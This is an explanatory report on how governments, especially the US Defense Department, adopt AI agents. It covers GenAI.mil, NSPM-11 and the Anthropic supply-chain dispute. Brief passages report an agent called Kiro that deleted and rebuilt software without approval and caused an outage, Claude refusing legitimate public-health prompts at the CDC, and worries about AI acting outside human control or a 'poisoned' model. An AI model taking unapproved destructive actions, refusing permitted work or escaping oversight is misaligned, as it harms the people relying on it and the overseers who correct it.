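# How governments build the capacity to use highly capable AI agents in security and the economy

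## What a government needs before it can use AI agents

State capacity is a government's ability to carry out what it has decided to do, such as collecting a tax, patrolling a border or paying pensions on time. Governments now want artificial intelligence (AI) to do part of this work in defence, intelligence, research and the running of the economy. A chatbot, which only answers questions, can do little of it, so their interest has moved to agents. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as code, databases or other software. For example, a chatbot can explain to an official how benefits appeals work, but an agent given an appeal and access to the necessary records and systems can open the file, look up the payments, compare them with the rules, draft a decision and enter it in the register.

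An agent is built around a model, a program that a company has trained on very large amounts of text and other data. The most capable models at any given time are called frontier models, and the few companies that train them, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are called frontier developers. Training and running a model both require compute, meaning chips, data centres and electricity. Running a trained model to do work is called inference, and customers usually pay for it by the token, a unit of text about the size of a short word.

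Training produces a very long list of numbers, the model weights, and anyone who has the weights and enough compute can run the model. Frontier developers mostly keep their weights secret and sell access over the internet. Developers of open-weight models publish theirs, so a ministry with its own data centre can run such a model without depending on the developer, though the model will be somewhat less capable. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones.

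By late 2026, AI agents can do a good deal of ordinary office work. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's account of a model it introduced in September, gives examples that include filling in online forms, updating customer records, analysing scientific data, and installing and testing software. Performance on longer jobs is usually measured by the time horizon. METR, an independent evaluator that publishes running measurements in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, defines this as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, that an agent is expected to complete with a given reliability, often 50%. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), a Center for a New American Security study by Egan, Michaels and Withers, put the time horizon for software work at about five minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and two hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5 (2025). The best agents now often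 finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

AI agents' abilities remain uneven. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) noted that leading systems could answer expert science questions but still fail to recover from basic errors in long tasks. In November 2026, the research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's tasks, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The group reported in *Our latest work* that none met its standard for an employee.

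### The six inputs

A benefits ministry that wants agents to prepare decisions on appeals needs six things, and buying one does not provide the others. It needs access to a model, compute that its security authorities have cleared for the data involved, data and software that the agent can reach, skilled people, legal authority, and assurance, which means the testing, security and monitoring that justify relying on a system.

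Access to a model is the easiest to buy, at least for a government that need not fear a foreign supplier cutting it off. Compute is harder to get because appeal files hold medical and financial details, which the ministry may send only to approved machines. OpenAI addressed this for US agencies with ChatGPT Gov, a version they can run inside cloud systems they already use. The amount of compute matters too, because a model often does better on hard problems when it can use more computing power on intermediate steps before it answers. A ministry with little approved compute will therefore get worse work from the same frontier model than one with more.

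*AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), proposes two measures of a country's computing capacity. "National Inference Compute" is the sustained rate at which the country can produce tokens of a given quality. "Compute Mobilization Latency" is the time between a political decision to use computing for a national purpose and the capacity running. The second is more useful to governments because they may own very little of the compute on their territory. Egan and colleagues reported that the United States houses about 74 per cent of the world's compute and that private companies own almost 94 per cent of that.

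Governments have more trouble with data than most companies do. *The AI Adoption Gap* (Vaintrob, 2025), written for the research organisation Forethought, lists the reasons: much of the information is sensitive, each body has its own rules for handling it, and a great deal of it is not digital. The ministry's payment records may be in one system, its medical reports in another and its older letters in a basement.

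Connecting these takes skilled people, who are scarce. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports that US federal agencies have posted more than 56,000 technical job advertisements since 2016, of which just under 3 per cent mentioned AI. Contractors can fill part of the gap, and were involved in 72 per cent of the fully deployed AI uses for which agencies gave details. But someone inside the ministry still has to judge whether the contractor's system works.

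Legal authority covers more than permission to automate. The ministry needs the power to share records between its own departments, to let software contribute to a decision about a citizen, and to spend the money. In the United States the last of these is awkward, because agencies start their budgets a year and a half before the fiscal year begins. The price of a given level of AI performance has meanwhile been falling by about 47 per cent a quarter, by an estimate in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. Over six quarters that comes to a roughly 45-fold drop. An official who budgets for today's price will be wrong by more than an order of magnitude, and one who guesses at tomorrow's has little to show the auditors. (Actual bills may fall much less, since agencies tend to move on to better models and use them more.)

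A government also needs assurance that its AI systems are properly tested and monitored. US agencies must report on testing, impact assessment, monitoring and appeals wherever AI output is "the principal basis" for a consequential outcome. Brookings found that more than 85 per cent of deployed uses of this kind lacked some of the required information. An agency may have run a test without reporting it, but outsiders cannot tell whether it did.

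The lack of a single input can leave the ministry with a chatbot instead of the agent it paid for. Suppose it has the model, cleared compute and engineers, but the law does not let it connect the model to the case files. The system can explain the appeals procedure in general terms and tidy up a letter, but it cannot find out that this claimant's payments stopped because of a mistyped address.

The same logic holds for quantities. Let each input set a ceiling on the number of appeals the ministry can settle in a week. The ministry's output is then the smallest of the ceilings:

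output = min(model, compute, data, people, law, assurance)

If a ministry has enough compute for agents to draft decisions on 20,000 appeals, connected records for 6,000, and enough officials to check 900, it can settle only 900. Doubling the number of officials who check drafts would double the output, but adding compute would not raise it. In practice these limits are a little less fixed, because good engineers can connect more data and agents can help write the connections, so the tightest limit changes over time. Still, this roughly explains why a government can announce one model purchase after another and have little to show for them.

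### A million programmers

A benefits office that gets this wrong ends up with a backlog, but the stakes can be higher in national security. Jim Mitre, of the research organisation RAND, described one such case in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, his testimony to a US Senate subcommittee on cybersecurity (Mitre, 2025). He asked what the US government would do if, in the next few years, a leading AI company announced that its coming model could produce the equivalent of a million computer programmers, as capable as the top 1 per cent of human ones, "at the touch of a button". Such a workforce could upset the balance between attack and defence in computer networks.

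The figure of a million agents is more plausible than it sounds. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, from October 2025, starts from an estimate that GPT-5 produced 19 trillion tokens a day. A person who thinks at 380 words a minute produces about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, so OpenAI's output would equal that of 80 million people. A second method, based on how many tokens GPT-5 used on software tasks that take a human an hour, gives between 2.4 million and 24 million. Epoch AI combined the two methods to reach an estimate of about 7 million, with a 90 per cent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million, counting only tasks that the model could already do. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million frontier-model agents at once. A million agents would use at most about 3 per cent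 of that capacity. The other half of the scenario, about the top 1 per cent, remains in doubt.

Suppose the company offers its million programmers to the government to find and repair weaknesses in public computer systems. The agents would need the source code, access to the networks, permission to alter systems in use, and people to approve the changes. If each agent proposed one repair a day and each repair took fifteen minutes to review, the government would need more than 31,000 full-time reviewers, or would have to trust automated checks instead. Most governments could supply none of this at short notice. A rival, or a criminal group with stolen access, could look for the same weaknesses without anyone's permission.

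Mitre set out five problems that artificial general intelligence (AI at or above human level across most mental tasks) would pose for national security. It might yield a decisive new weapon, shift the balance of power more gradually, help non-experts to build dangerous weapons, act outside human control, or drive states into a destabilising race. If a single breakthrough can disable an enemy's ability to strike back, getting it first matters most. But if the balance of power shifts gradually, Mitre argued, military history suggests that the ability to adopt a technology matters more than being first to invent it.

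The senior national security figures whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed often took the second view. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, compared a military that cannot absorb AI to a guest at a feast whose "jaw is wired shut". OpenAI sells models and gains from wider adoption, so the paper's emphasis calls for some caution, but Danzig's point applies whichever company's models a military buys. In practice, both routes require the listed inputs. Mitre told the senators that even the search for a decisive weapon required enough compute, the right networks and operators free to experiment.

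A government also has to understand such an announcement when it comes. Egan and colleagues observed that technical expertise in advanced AI is concentrated in a few companies, and they called for governments to be able to notice new capabilities and risks, change policy quickly, and contain incidents. RAND has begun to run exercises in which participants, led by a simulated national security adviser, work through a crisis caused by advanced AI (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025, *Infinite Potential*).

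### The adoption gap

Vaintrob's report for Forethought is the fullest argument that the US government is not getting ready. Its evidence, from early 2025, was that private-sector job advertisements were four times as likely as public-sector ones to involve AI, and that public-sector professionals reported using AI less than most Americans did. The causes include gaps in the inputs above: too little talent, ageing computer systems, scattered data and burdensome legal requirements. Officials also have little incentive to try new tools, because they are blamed for failures and get little reward for saving money.

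Vaintrob expected the gap to widen. Companies that use AI well earn profits and experience that help them use it better, while those that don't use it well lose ground to competitors. The gap can also grow when an agency stays the same number of years behind. If AI improved by the same amount every year, an agency two years behind would always trail by the same amount. But if AI's capability doubled every year, the agency would always have a quarter of the leaders' capability, and the difference would double every year. Vaintrob acknowledged that this could change if AI progress plateaued or if adoption were made a top national priority.

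If the federal government does not change, two bad outcomes follow. In the first, which Vaintrob called "state capacity collapse", the government becomes largely ineffective and AI companies in practice regulate themselves. In the second, agencies hold back for years until a crisis, such as a humiliating foreign hack, makes them rush to install powerful systems with little testing and few staff who understand them. By then the market may have shrunk to one or two suppliers who can dictate terms. For the first case, Vaintrob suggested building substitutes outside the federal government, such as independent auditors of AI companies. For the second, experts could stand ready to join agencies at short notice, with tools and procedures prepared in advance.

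According to Brookings, 41 agencies reported more than 3,600 uses of AI in 2025, five times the number for 2023, though clearer reporting rules probably account for some of the rise. Nearly 60 per cent of the uses whose stage was known had not got past the pilot stage. The figures do not include a matching count for industry, so they do not show whether the gap has grown.

Adopting AI quickly also carries risks, which Vaintrob's report discusses at length. Whoever controls a government's AI systems may be able to change what those systems do or gain access to the data behind them. Automated processes may fail where reliability matters more than speed, and other states may see rapid adoption as a threat and race to match it. The closest example of rushed adoption is the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the modernisation and cost-cutting drive that Elon Musk led in early 2025. Brookings'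 *How DOGE's modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption* argues that the drive may have made adoption harder. Staff cuts in the same months put recently hired AI specialists at particular risk, because agencies could dismiss new employees more easily. DOGE is a warning about only one kind of rapid adoption, since it combined new technology with mass dismissals and nobody can cleanly separate their effects.

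Vaintrob replied that some measures serve both speed and security, so "faster or slower" is the wrong choice to argue over. Technical staff are the clearest example, because an engineer who can install an agent can also test it and tell when a supplier is overcharging. Better data systems also help if they control what each agent may read. Simpler procurement is a less certain case. Vaintrob proposed that one agency's approval of a product should carry over to others, which saves months of duplicate review, but any flaw the first reviewers missed would reach the other agencies too. Where a safeguard does slow things down, Vaintrob wanted it to be easy to follow, arguing that agencies under pressure will drop one that is not.

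In an online discussion of *The AI Adoption Gap*, a reader named Michael argued that a government that depends on AI will hesitate to restrict the companies that supply it, and that American regulation lacked willingness far more than competence. Michael also said the report gave no evidence for its claim that gradual adoption is safer. Vaintrob agreed that more analysis would be welcome and shared the worry about dependence, but argued that regulation needs both willingness and competence. Vaintrob also argued that suppliers would have even more influence over a government with no expertise of its own, or with only one company to buy from. Neither had data on which effect is larger. The answer probably depends largely on whether an agency's own staff could move its work from one developer to another if they had to.

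## How defence and intelligence agencies bring in models and agents

The best-documented attempt to bring commercial AI into security work is GenAI.mil, an internal US Department of Defense website that provides access to private companies' models. The department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, opened the site in December 2025 to more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors, with Google's Gemini as the first model. *GenAI.mil and Three Implications for National Security's AI Era* (2026), an article from the Center for a New American Security, reports that the site launched 54 days after the launch order.

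Other models took much longer. The Department of War promised OpenAI's ChatGPT about two months after the launch, in the press release *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*. By June 2026 OpenAI expected it to go live in "early July", as Konkel and Kelley reported in *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says* (2026). Staff got it on 31 August, together with xAI's Grok. Officials had also promised Anthropic's Claude, but staff did not get it that day.

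### From contract to daily use

The first step in bringing a model into the Pentagon is a contract, in which the company and the Pentagon agree on how the model may be used. They could not agree on terms for Claude. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reported that Anthropic insisted on ruling out mass surveillance of Americans and use in lethal autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon demanded freedom to use the model for any lawful purpose. The two sides ended up in court.

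Once a company has a contract, its product needs security approval. The Pentagon rates cloud systems by "Impact Level", based on how sensitive the data they may hold is. Level 5 is the highest rating for data that are unclassified but not public, such as a unit's supply plans. Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok have all reached it. ChatGPT was approved only after months of security testing, according to *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026).

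Security approval is about protecting information. A model can keep a supply plan secure and still get the fuel figures wrong when summarising it. Pentagon officials say they also test how reliable their AI workflows are, but a Level 5 rating alone is not evidence of reliability.

The next step is installation, which is far harder for classified work than for unclassified work. In remarks covered by DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026), Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, explained that secret and top secret work cannot run on an ordinary commercial cloud. It needs a separate, "air-gapped" cloud that has no connection to outside networks and that only the department can use. A developer can update its public service overnight, but someone has to bring each new version across the air gap, and the machines to run it must already be on the other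 side. Classified users can therefore easily fall behind the public.

In May 2026 the department announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their products on classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). An agreement does not mean staff can already use the product. In July Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, still described bringing GenAI.mil's models to higher classification levels as a plan, as Edwards reported in *Cameron Stanley* (2026).

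The shortage of secure compute adds to the delay. The Pentagon has asked for close to $30 billion in fiscal year 2027 for "AI Arsenal", an initiative that would pay for supercomputers and the infrastructure to power them. Michael said the department needed more capacity before it could take on more demanding uses. He also worried that local opposition to data centres and a lack of electricity, which money alone may not fix, would hold up construction.

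Next, someone has to connect the model to the department's data. Andrew Mapes, a senior Pentagon AI official, said in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that none of the department's AI tools would succeed "if we don't have our own data house in order". In June, the department moved GAMECHANGER, a search tool for more than 50,000 defence policy documents, to GenAI.mil. This was one of the easier connections to make because the documents were already in one collection and the department wanted all its employees to be able to search them.

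If an office marks a harmless document as secret, an agent on an unclassified network cannot read it. In October 2026 the Pentagon launched a pilot programme that uses AI to manage classification. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that the memo behind the programme blamed outdated procedures for "dysfunction" that endangered the department's mission. Such a tool could make a great deal more material available to agents, but wrongly marking a secret document as unclassified would put it on a less protected network.

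In the last step, staff use the models and agents. Since about March 2026, they have been able to build their own agents with Agent Designer, a Google tool inside Gemini that requires no programming. For example, a logistics officer could describe a weekly fuel report in plain English, and the tool would assemble an agent that reads the spreadsheets and drafts the report. The officer could then share the agent with colleagues. The Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer* gives similar examples, including agents that turn images into memos and apps that analyse financial data.

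At this stage the delay comes from training staff. Michael said in June that 50,000 staff had signed up for training and that there was still a waiting list. Those 50,000 were about 3 per cent of the platform's 1.5 million users at the time. Users are supposed to check an agent's draft before they submit it, which is harder if nobody has taught them what mistakes to expect.

How much damage an agent's mistake can do depends on what the agent is allowed to change. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (2026) describes a reported case at Amazon in which an agent called Kiro tried to upgrade a piece of software by deleting it and starting again. The agent didn't need anyone's approval, and the result was a 13-hour outage. An agent that can only write drafts could not have caused this. Most of the popular agents on GenAI.mil seem to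 be drafting agents, which produce reports on lessons learned or estimates of what an operation requires.

The department also plans agents for work much closer to combat. Its Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), which runs GenAI.mil, has started an "Agent Network" with the US command for the Indo-Pacific. The CDAO lists "initial targeting agents" among the results due in the first year. Michael said in June that staff still drew up target lists "independent of AI", and that AI could help choose when to strike based on weather and the position of friendly forces. The two statements are compatible if "targeting" means planning strikes on targets that people have chosen, but the CDAO's short description does not make clear whether it does.

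### What the GenAI.mil figures measure

Michael said that only 80,000 people in the department were using AI in December 2025. GenAI.mil passed one million users within about two months and had almost 1.7 million at the start of July (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). In late September, a senior official reported more than two million users in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*).

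The September figure is the most informative because it counts people who used the platform in a given week. Most of the earlier figures probably include anyone who had ever tried it. Michael's claim in June that 1.5 million people were using AI "every day" is hard to believe. Eleven days later, the CDAO (2026) announced that 1.6 million people had used the platform since its launch, so nearly all of them would have to be daily users. It also reported "tens of millions" of prompts (requests to a model). Even 90 million would average only 56 per person over six months, or about two a week.

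Counts of agents are even harder to interpret. Staff had built more than 103,000 by mid-April, less than five weeks after Agent Designer became available. In June the CDAO wrote of "hundreds of thousands" of agents, but in August CNAS put the figure at 100,000. CNAS may have used an old count, or the two organisations may have counted different things.

The number of sessions is a better measure of use than the number of agents. Breaking Defense defined a session as one use of one agent by one person, and an official told the outlet that there had been 1.1 million by mid-April, or about 11 per agent. Since a popular agent can account for thousands of sessions a week, many others must have had only a handful, and some were probably experiments that their makers never opened again. The official put the current rate at about 180,000 sessions a week, below the five-week average of 220,000, so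 use may have fallen a little after an initial surge.

These counts don't measure whether the department works better, and officials have mostly offered anecdotes as evidence that it does. Michael said that a report to Congress that would otherwise take 200 hours of staff time could take five. In DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026), Jacob Glassman, a deputy assistant secretary of defence, described a team that had lost staff and used GenAI.mil to produce a report for Congress. The team told him it was their best in five years. Glassman did not name the report, and the team was judging its own work.

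Glassman doubted that there would be "cold, hard metrics" for all the gains, and compared measuring them to measuring what offices gained by replacing typewriters with computers. The comparison is fair for the department as a whole, because too many other things change at once. At the time, the Pentagon was losing staff through a resignation programme and was at war with Iran. But a single task is much easier to measure. The department could pick fifty routine reports at random, have half of them written with GenAI.mil, count the hours (including time spent checking), and ask readers who don't know which are which to mark the errors. If a report now takes five hours instead of 200, even a small trial would show it.

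### NSPM-11

On 5 June 2026, President Trump issued *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026) to speed up the whole process. It covers the military, the intelligence agencies and any other agency with a national security role, and its policy has four "pillars".

The first pillar, adoption, requires agencies to look for missions where AI would help, remove unnecessary barriers, and make frontier models broadly available "without delay". The second, adaptation, is that agencies should normally adapt commercial or open-source technology to the task, though they may build their own where security or the mission makes a commercial product unsuitable. The third, assurance, is that systems must be reliable and controllable, and no company may be able to switch off or alter a system the military depends on without the government's approval. The fourth, accountability,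 keeps commanders and agency heads responsible for lawful use and forbids using AI for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance.

Most of the detailed orders had a deadline of 90 or 120 days, which fell on 3 September or 3 October. Together, the orders address all six inputs a government needs.

| Input | Main orders in NSPM-11 | Due in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Update procurement so that agencies can quickly bring in the most advanced models from several vendors | 3 October |
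| Compute | Draw up a roadmap for secure computing facilities and an AI test range | 3 September |
| Data | Start exchanges of data and models that agencies can reach from separate secure networks | 3 October |
| People | Begin setting up a reserve of outside experts, and create a training curriculum | 3 October |
| Legal authority | Update the directive on autonomous weapons, issue a policy on governing AI in national security systems, and add a classified annex | 3 September |
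| Assurance | Write a joint security strategy and standard testing methods | 3 October |

The procurement order is meant to close the gap between the models available to the public and those available to national security staff, and to end reliance on a single supplier. Offering several models on one website does not fully end that reliance. Google's Agent Designer belongs to Gemini, while ChatGPT has its own tool for building custom assistants, so an office that has put its routines into Agent Designer may have to rebuild them before it can switch.

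The compute order only required officials to produce a roadmap, by early September, for giving all national security agencies adequate access to computing. The roadmap should include new high-security facilities for running "next-generation" systems at scale, and a test range where agencies could try AI on national security tasks. Building a secure data centre takes much longer than writing a plan, and both the facilities and the test range depend on Congress providing the money.

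Trump also ordered agencies to help willing companies protect their most advanced technology, including against distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). The government can therefore offer developers more than contracts. For example, it might share intelligence about threats or help vet their staff.

NSPM-11 replaced National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), which President Biden had issued in 2024. The White House said in its fact sheet that NSM-25 had burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates" and left the military dependent on single vendors. The second criticism also applies to the administration's own platform, GenAI.mil, which had been offering models from one vendor, Google, for six months when Trump signed the new memorandum.

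Two former officials, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, agree in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* that the government wants both speed and safeguards, but they differ in emphasis. Michael Horowitz, formerly of the Pentagon, saw more continuity than change, especially in the principle that people in the chain of command stay responsible. Vinh Nguyen, the first chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency (NSA), pointed to a shift in who does the testing. Frontier models went through voluntary tests at a civilian standards body under Biden, whereas under NSPM-11 security agencies build their own means of testing and write assurance requirements into contracts.

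Nguyen described the government as a large customer for a technology that it did not design and "cannot easily walk away from", and saw the memorandum as an attempt to gain some leverage over its suppliers. Horowitz's main doubt was about implementation, because rules on accountability work only if the people enforcing them accept limits on their own power. Horowitz questioned whether people would trust this White House to accept such limits. Both wanted Congress to play a larger role.

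The first and third pillars are also in tension, because testing new models rigorously makes it harder to supply them without delay. ChatGPT reached GenAI.mil late partly because of security testing. Standard tests that every agency accepts would ease this tension, for the same reason that the shared approvals Vaintrob proposed would. Until such tests exist, officials will have to decide case by case how much delay is acceptable.

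Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of this agencies delivered on time. The annex is classified, and White House officials review several of the other products before publication, so a lack of announcements does not mean that agencies missed the deadlines. A few public steps are consistent with the orders. ChatGPT and Grok joined GenAI.mil three days before the first deadline, though the Pentagon had planned to add them since December 2025. New Pentagon guidance on writing software with AI took effect on 8 September (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*). The classification pilot followed in October. These steps are little evidence of whether the compute roadmap is finished or the data exchanges have started.

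In November the Pentagon renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office because of an executive order of 29 September, in which Trump told agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law allows. Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026) notes that the new term covers the same technologies as the old one. The office keeps its programmes and its head, Cameron Stanley, and the new name does not mean that it runs superhuman systems.

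### The NSA, Britain and China

The NSA, which spies on foreign communications and protects US government networks, is seeking access to "all" AI models, a senior official said in August (DiMolfetta, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, 2026). The agency has a leading role in a new government programme that tests models, but companies join voluntarily, and its deputy director did not say which ones had joined.

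An agency like the NSA has good reason to want every model, because to defend networks it needs to know what attackers could do even with the models it has not bought. Testing access may be enough for that, but running a model on classified intelligence again requires a contract, approval and secure compute. A voluntary programme also leaves a gap, since a developer that stays out could have the model that the NSA most needs to see.

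Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is planning the UK Cyber Shield, a national fleet of "red" and "blue" AI agents, according to The Stack's *The UK wants AI agents running “national-level” cyber ops*. In computer security, red teams play the attacker and blue teams defend. The agents would scan internet addresses belonging to important British organisations for exposed weaknesses, combine the results into a national picture, and help to fix what they find, starting with the government and critical sectors.

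So far the Cyber Shield is a blueprint. The director of GCHQ, the NCSC's parent intelligence agency, mentioned it in a speech on 27 May, and on 7 July two NCSC officials published a call for partners in industry and universities. They wrote that neither the NCSC nor the government could build and run it alone.

One difficulty will be getting authority to change other people's computers. Like the million programmers in Mitre's scenario, the agents would need permission to make repairs and people to approve them, but here many of the systems would belong to private companies. If an agent finds a flaw in the software that controls a water company's pumps, the company will want its own engineers to approve the repair, because a mistake could stop the pumps. The Pentagon mostly avoids this problem with GenAI.mil, whose agents work on the Pentagon's own networks and often produce work no riskier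 than a draft.

China's armed forces can also draw on civilian AI, and they do not need the developer's agreement to use open-weight models. In 2024, researchers linked to the People's Liberation Army described a question-answering tool for military use that they had built on Llama, an open-weight model from the US company Meta. Papers like this are evidence of interest and some skill, but they do not show how many officers use such tools or whether the tools work well in the field.

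American officials often use China as an argument for speed. Trump wrote in NSPM-11 that competitors were deploying military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight", but gave no examples. Michael argued that China's chips were less advanced than America's, but that it had plenty of electricity and could build data centres wherever it liked. He was defending a $30 billion budget request at the time, and electricity and building sites are only part of what a military needs to use AI. NSPM-11 also orders the director of national intelligence to prioritise collecting and analysing information on foreign AI, including how it is used.

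## Who controls a model that a military depends on

Claude was not on GenAI.mil when ChatGPT and Grok were added because Anthropic and the Pentagon could not agree on who decides what the military may do with it. The same question arises with any model that a government buys instead of building. A supplier can limit how its customer uses a model through the contract, refusals trained into the model, control of new versions, and withdrawal of the service. If the model runs on the government's own machines, the supplier cannot switch it off but keeps much of its other influence.

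### Four ways to limit use

When an agency reaches a model over the internet, the developer can close the account at any time, and its software can block requests that look harmful. The developer can do neither when the government runs its own copy. The best public evidence for this is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin's decision on part of the Anthropic dispute. The Pentagon had been using Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work. Anthropic submitted sworn statements that it could not see the department's prompts, alter a deployed copy or shut one down, and the government offered no evidence to the contrary. A contractor that hosts the model might still be able to switch it off, so the government is fully protected from interference only on machines it controls.

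Contract terms still apply when a model runs on government machines, but the supplier can hardly monitor or enforce them. Anthropic banned the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a person making the decision. It had no technical means of enforcing these bans and could not directly see what the department was doing. If an office had broken a ban, Anthropic would have had to learn of it from someone else, and could then have sued or stopped supplying new versions.

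A model's tendency to refuse certain requests is part of its weights, so it stays with the model wherever it runs. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, used the ordinary commercial version of Claude and found that it refused some prompts. Developers train models to be careful about dangerous diseases, and a model cannot easily distinguish an epidemiologist from a terrorist. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. A customer can find many such refusals by testing a model before using it, but removing them requires retraining, which the customer normally has to ask the developer to do if the model is closed.

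The supplier's control of new versions is the hardest of these limits to escape. Anthropic has to train a new model to replace the old one because it cannot patch Claude like ordinary software, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test the replacement before anyone uses it. The Pentagon can therefore turn down a version it dislikes, but it cannot make the next one itself. It can keep using the old model for a while, but models improve so quickly that a military that stopped updating would soon be far behind. A supplier could also deliver a new version with a flaw that the tests miss, and the case against Anthropic eventually rested on this possibility.

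### How the dispute unfolded

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's two bans were in force throughout.

The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two bans. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services.

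On 24 February Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems. Or the government might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions. Lin observed that these threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential. Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February.

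Accounts of the designation give different dates because it happened in stages. On 27 February, President Trump used social media to tell every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave the military six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth publicly announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal determination, which is the legal act, is dated 3 March, and Anthropic received notice of it the next day.

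Within days, the Pentagon's chief information officer gave staff 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. The designation barred Anthropic from selling to the Pentagon, directly or through another contractor, for use in national security systems, which include those used for intelligence and for commanding forces. The Pentagon also cancelled its contracts with the company, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Yet on the morning of 4 March, Emil Michael, who had written the memo justifying the designation, sent Amodei new contract language with the comment "I think we are very close here."

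Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts, because Hegseth had relied on two laws. Lin, in California, dealt with the narrower law, which covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and set that designation aside on 27 August. Michael's memo had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude in the middle of an operation, but the government had since dropped this claim and argued instead that a future version might be "poisoned". It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Lin concluded that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising them in public. The government admitted that no statute authorised the ban on contractors doing business with Anthropic.

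The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, reviewed the designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In April it refused to suspend the designation, saying it was reluctant to manage the Pentagon's AI supply during a war. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion at length. The majority held that the 2018 law covers "any person" who may "manipulate" a product to deny its function, whatever the motive. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the majority said the Pentagon needs new versions because it "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law, so the rulings do not contradict each other on that point. They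 differ on free speech, because the appeals judges found that the Pentagon had acted over a refused contract term, not over Anthropic's opinions.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 20 November Morse predicted that the court would probably grant the request (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026), but no decision had appeared by early December. For now the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems, including the parts that contractors supply. The label does not stop civilian agencies from using Claude, or defence companies from using it in work unrelated to the Pentagon.

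### What NSPM-11 changes

Three months after the designation, Trump made the Pentagon's position general policy in NSPM-11. The memorandum directs agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company is able to disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system that personnel depend on for their missions, or to change it materially without the government's knowledge and approval.

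The test is what a supplier can do, regardless of its intentions. The evidence before Lin indicated that Anthropic could not switch off or alter a deployed copy of Claude Gov, so the model already met much of this test. A service that an agency uses over the internet would fail it unless the developer gave up its usual power to close accounts.

It is less clear how the clause applies to trained refusals. A model that refuses to plan a strike does prevent one use of the system, but nearly every commercial model refuses some requests, and a ban on all refusals would leave agencies with few models to buy. A sensible reading would let a supplier keep refusals that the government knows about and has accepted. The clause also does not require anyone to supply the next version of a model. In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), a note to clients, the law firm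 Crowell & Moring expects the memorandum's principles to become contract requirements. Agencies and companies will probably settle such questions in those contracts.

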